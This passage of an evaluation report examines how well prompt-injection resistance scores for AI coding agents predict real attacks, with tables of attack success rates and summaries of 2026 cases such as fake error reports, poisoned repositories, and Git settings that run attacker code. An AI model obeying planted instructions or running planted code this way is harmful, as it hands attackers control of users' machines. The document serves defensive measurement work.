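Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the products' own defences and to differences between the simulation and real use. They also note that the hand-written attacks could use only the tool description, although the original method has a stronger channel. The same limit applied in the simulation, so it doesn't explain the drop. A more likely contributor is that the simulation scored only the agent's first response and never ran a command, so it left out anything the harness does after the model makes its choice.

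Developers can measure the effect of a product's safeguards by running the same attacks with the safeguards on and off. Anthropic has published such comparisons in its system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. Its safeguards include probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. *Prompt Injection Robustness* (hugobowne) summarises the browser results from an April 2026 card, and VentureBeat gives a February card's results for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface.

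| Model and test | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 80.4% | 7.4% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | 55.4% | 4.1% | 93% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | 0.7% (1 of 148) | 0% | too few successes to tell |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |

Safeguards stopped about nine in ten of the browser attacks on Opus 4.6 but only about a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks on the graphical interface. The 200 attempts probably explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, readers can't assume that safeguards will be as effective in one test as in another.

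On the February card's coding tasks, Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in 200 attempts without safeguards, so adding them could not improve the result. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on a June card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Opus 4.6 despite being newer. A stronger attack seems a more likely reason than a weaker model, but the two rates aren't enough to tell, and a reader comparing successive cards could easily mistake a stronger attack for a weaker model. Buyers had even less information for comparing developers in February, when VentureBeat marked the equivalent results with and without safeguards as "Not published" for two other developers.

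The results in the September card for Fable 5.1 are harder to attribute to a single model. On a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% on graphical interfaces. Gray Swan switched off the safeguards against prompt injection but left on the general classifiers, which pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8 and did so in roughly half of the coding runs.

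Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs in which Opus 4.8 took over and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anthropic concludes that the fallback does not weaken the system. The figures are consistent with that, but five successes are too few to reveal a moderate difference. A figure that combines the two models is the right one for someone who uses the product, but it is a weaker guide to how Fable 5.1 would behave in another company's harness, without the fallback.

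The comparison with other developers' models has a similar problem. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, but Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested these models through the developers' public services, which may add their own safeguards.

Anthropic's adaptive tests on coding, computer use and browsing compare results with and without the probes. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker may refine attacks against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. This is a fair reason to expect the same kinds of attack to succeed less often in real use, but it doesn't apply to kinds that the tests leave out.

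### From one agent to another

When an attack works on one agent and fails on another, the second agent may be more resistant, or the attack may not suit it. Xie and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell which. They replaced the model in each simulated tool and reran the attacks they had refined against Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model in the simulated tool | Cursor | Copilot | Cline | Trae | Windsurf | Average |
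| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 85% | 95% | 89% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 0% | 95% | 29% | 15% | 40% |
| Grok-4 | 52% | 1% | 14% | 24% | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 0% | 23% | 2% | 34% | 16% |

The three added models averaged 26%. All four models are now old, but the pattern matters more here than the exact percentages. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The tools' order under Sonnet 4 has a rank correlation of 0.9 with their order under GPT-5, 0.6 with Grok-4 and 0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only five tools, even 0.9 could be chance (p = 0.08).

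On Copilot, the refined attacks' success rate fell from 85% with Sonnet 4 to almost zero with GPT-5. Xie and colleagues suggest that the attacks had come to depend on how Sonnet 4 processed Copilot's prompt, which runs all the tool descriptions together on one line. If they are right, the low rate reflects a poor fit between these attacks and GPT-5, and a new search against Copilot with GPT-5 might find attacks that work. On Cline with GPT-5, the refined attacks still succeeded 95% of the time and even the hand-written ones reached 55%, so that combination seems weak whether or not the attacks are refined.

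Attacks can also transfer better in one direction between agents than in the other. *Trojan Horse* replayed poisoned repositories that had already worked against at least one agent. Data-theft attacks developed against one particular agent succeeded 78.6% of the time on other agents, while attacks developed against other agents succeeded 32.3% of the time on that one. CAISI saw the same asymmetry between robust and weak models. An agent can therefore look resistant to a set of attacks largely because the tester developed them on a weaker one.

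Public red-teaming competitions are the largest source of attacks by independent people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, several AI developers and the US and UK government institutes, describe a large one. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from such competitions, removing duplicates and keeping attacks that worked across many of the targeted models.

This selection makes the benchmark more useful for comparing new models, since an attack that works on several systems is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. But it removes attacks that work on only one model. For example, if participants find 100 attacks on agent A and 30 of them also work on other agents, the benchmark leaves out the other 70, even though an attacker could use any of them against someone who uses agent A.

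Anthropic also notes a bias in the other direction. Models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored many attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets, which also allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. This makes comparisons among the remaining models fairer, but their scores measure only resistance to attacks made for other models. A competition aimed at one of these models would probably find more attacks that work against it.

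The same caution applies to Shade, the automatic attacker from Gray Swan that Anthropic uses for its adaptive coding test. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so a low attack success rate on a new model may partly mean that Shade has not yet adapted to it. However, older attacks sometimes keep working. The attacks in the September card's browser test came from testing Opus 4.7, and they still succeed against newer models that run without the additional safeguards.

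Products from different developers also share some weaknesses. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a single demonstration attack that worked on Claude Code with three Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. One example can't show how common such attacks are, but it means a company running both tools can't assume that one will resist an attack that works on the other.

### Four attacks from 2026

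For each attack that became public during 2026, a tester can also check whether the six families of operators (wording, characters, framing, position, carrier and link to the user's task) would have produced it from an ordinary seed.

Scores carry over most clearly to an attack that uses a fake error report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) demonstrated the attack through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. The attacker plants text in a report, and the agent reads it when a developer asks it to fix open errors. A carrier operator would produce this attack by moving an instruction from a tool's error message to an error-tracking service.

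Producing the variant is easier than predicting how well it works. Patel and Pai's error messages failed on Codex, perhaps because the agent had another tool to fall back on. According to Virtual Uncle's *A Fake Error Message Can Now Hijack Your AI Coding Agent*, Tenet planted text in error reports instead and reported an 85% success rate on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A 0% result for error messages on Codex would therefore have been a very poor guide to error reports. In Tenet's test, the user had asked the agent to act on the reports that held the planted text, so following it looked like part of the task. The two tests also had different malicious goals.

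Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on the planted text. These two figures don't give a success rate, because an organisation can be exposed without its agent reading a planted report.

The other three cases concern code as well as text. The Miasma worm, from June, was a real campaign. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes repositories in which the attacker had planted an instruction file for coding agents, changed the project's test command, and added a task that a code editor starts when someone opens the folder. Existing operators cover the instruction file, a standard carrier that here presents the malicious step as necessary setup. The altered test command is the kind of planted code that CIPR uses. The editor task runs without an agent, so measures of an agent's resistance don't cover it.

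All three routes started the same script, so a developer who later finds that it ran can't tell from the script alone whether the agent followed an instruction, ran the tests, or wasn't involved. This problem will often come up when comparing scores with incidents, because people who write incident reports usually work backwards from the damage.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, also from June, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, showed an attack from a repository that contained no malicious code. The user asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent hit an ordinary error and ran the documented fix, which fetched a command from outside the repository and executed it, giving the attacker control of the machine.

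Operators could have produced most of this. Setup instructions and error messages are known carriers, and half of CIPR's runs put the malicious code in a separate script. But none of the six operator families moves the harmful part out of the repository. A tester would have to add an operator that does, and might then discard its results. A judge reading the files would find no malicious goal and could label the variant equivalent, and in a container with no outside connection, the attack would fail against every agent. To show that the variant works, the tester would have to run it with a mock version of the outside source.

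Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including anything a script fetches. This suggests measuring how often an agent reads a script before running it and whether it follows the script's external calls.

GitSpawn, published in September, is less like the mutation operators. Blake (2026), in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, traces it to routine checks that many coding tools run when they start up in a folder. The checks use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A setting in the repository could make the harness run the attacker's code during a check, before the model had acted.

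When the harness runs code from repository settings without a decision by the model, changing the wording, framing or position of planted text makes no difference. An agent could withstand many text variants and still run the attacker's code when the folder is opened. A trace that begins with the model's first tool call would show nothing unusual. To find this flaw, testers must treat repository settings as a carrier and record every process the harness starts, including those before the first call to the model. The results should also differ from those for planted instructions. The same setting triggers the same code each time, so one run per harness version may be enough, and a software update can remove the flaw completely.

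Three quarters is not a reliable estimate of the share of real attacks that operators cover. Researchers publish what is new, so they rarely report the ordinary attacks that any operator would generate. Hindsight inflates the estimate, because almost any attack looks like a change of carrier once it has been described. A fair test would fix the list of operators and carriers first, then have people who had not seen the attacks' outcomes decide which attacks it covers.

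### Checking scores against later results

No published study appears to correlate agents' resistance scores with later incidents or independent red-team results. Only a few single comparisons exist.

The results of one independent attack agree with the scores. On the June card, adaptive attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8. A few weeks later, in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) got an attack to work on Fable 5 in some of ten runs. The attack had worked more reliably on Opus 4.8, and veganmosfet judged Fable 5 probably more robust. This is mild support at best, because a meaningless score would put two models in the same order as the attack half the time.

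In another comparison, the score carried over poorly. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test full products, in the versions available on 17 July 2026, on 72 scenarios hidden from Anthropic. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent work without asking for approval, while a classifier blocks calls that look dangerous. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts against each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded in this mode. For each model, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all the attempts were independent, and 4.1% if the ten attempts at each scenario always have the same outcome.

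Willison (2026) reports that in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger broke Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warns that these samples are small. The 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%, but no rate in that interval is close to the one Trajectory Labs measured.

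Both results can be right, because the 72 scenarios were a sample of prompt injections, while Rehberger built an attack for this particular product. After a reader commented, Willison added that the attack was not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model unknowingly ran planted code and never followed a malicious instruction. The score may therefore have been accurate for planted instructions without predicting how the product would handle planted code.

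In a few of Rehberger's runs, the model noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A safeguard that stops an attacker's commands can therefore also stop a repair, an effect that no test of the model alone could predict.

Incident databases are not yet a good substitute for such tests. The OECD's AI incidents monitor includes an entry on the 0DIN repository, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). The entry's full title refers to compromised developer machines, but researchers were demonstrating the attack. If a study counted such entries as incidents, the agents that researchers examine most would look the least safe.

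### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would publish each agent's score, the exact version tested and the scoring formula before anyone collects the outcomes. Publishing the formula first matters because a researcher could otherwise choose among several reasonable scores after seeing the results. If they tried five unrelated scores and reported the best, there would be a 23% chance that at least one correlated significantly with the outcome by luck.

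Teams that have not seen the scored attacks would then write new ones, with the same time limit and number of attempts for every agent. They would attack the complete product with its default settings. Planted instructions, planted code and harness flaws need separate scores, because Rehberger's attack and GitSpawn suggest that a score for one is a poor predictor of the others.

The number of agents limits what such a study can find. The table shows the rank correlation a study must exceed to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the study's approximate chance of exceeding it if the true correlation is 0.6.

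| Agents | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.65 | 42% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 80% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 94% |

With ten agents, the study would more likely than not miss a relationship strong enough to be useful, and even that assumes the agents are independent. If the model determines most of the result, ten products built on two models are closer to two independent agents than to ten. Testing more versions of one product adds even less information.

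Random error weakens the correlation further. If reliability is the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences, then roughly:

**observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcomes)**

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the scores have a reliability of 0.7, and the outcomes, which come from a few attacks per agent, have a reliability of 0.5. The expected observed correlation is then about 0.47, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with ten agents. More seeds and more independent attacks would help as much as more agents.

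A strong correlation could also just reflect the agents' age. Newer agents probably get better scores and also resist new attacks better, so the release date might predict resistance just as well as the score does. Test suite size caused the same problem in the studies of mutants and real bugs. To justify a large campaign, researchers should therefore check whether the score predicts resistance better than simpler measures, such as the release date or the success rate of a few public attacks.

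Testing the score against real incidents would take longer, and the study would need to know how much poisoned material each agent met. These invented figures for one year show why:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Sessions in which poisoned material reached the agent | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 5 |
| Successes per 100,000 sessions | 1 | 10 |
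| Success rate after delivery | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Agent A has twice as many incidents as agent B, but agent B has ten times as many per session. The two are equally resistant once the material arrives. A resistance score based on delivered attacks should predict only that last result, shown in the last row.

Companies can't easily count how often planted instructions reach their agents. A company can search its logs for instructions that its agent or filter flagged, but this misses the attacks that nobody noticed, which matter most. An agent that flags more attacks would also seem to have met more of them. Auditing a random sample of sessions would avoid this bias, but reviewers would have to read many sessions in which nothing happened. Researchers could also plant harmless marked instructions in the repositories of developers who agree to it, which would show how often each agent reads such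 material. Measuring how often the agent obeys them would be less informative, since following a harmless instruction may be reasonable.

Successful attacks may also be too rare to distinguish good agents from slightly worse ones. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 0.2% requires delivering about 23,500 attacks to each agent. Independent red teams can produce that many, but few companies would see that many real attacks, and fewer would share the records. The red-team comparison is therefore the practical place to start.

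The researchers would need to repeat the red-team test because products change every few weeks and attackers adapt. A score might be a good guide to how agents rank against attacks over the next three months but a poor one over the next year. Running new red-team rounds at fixed intervals, on both the original and current versions, would show how quickly a score goes out of date and whether new attacks or product changes are responsible.
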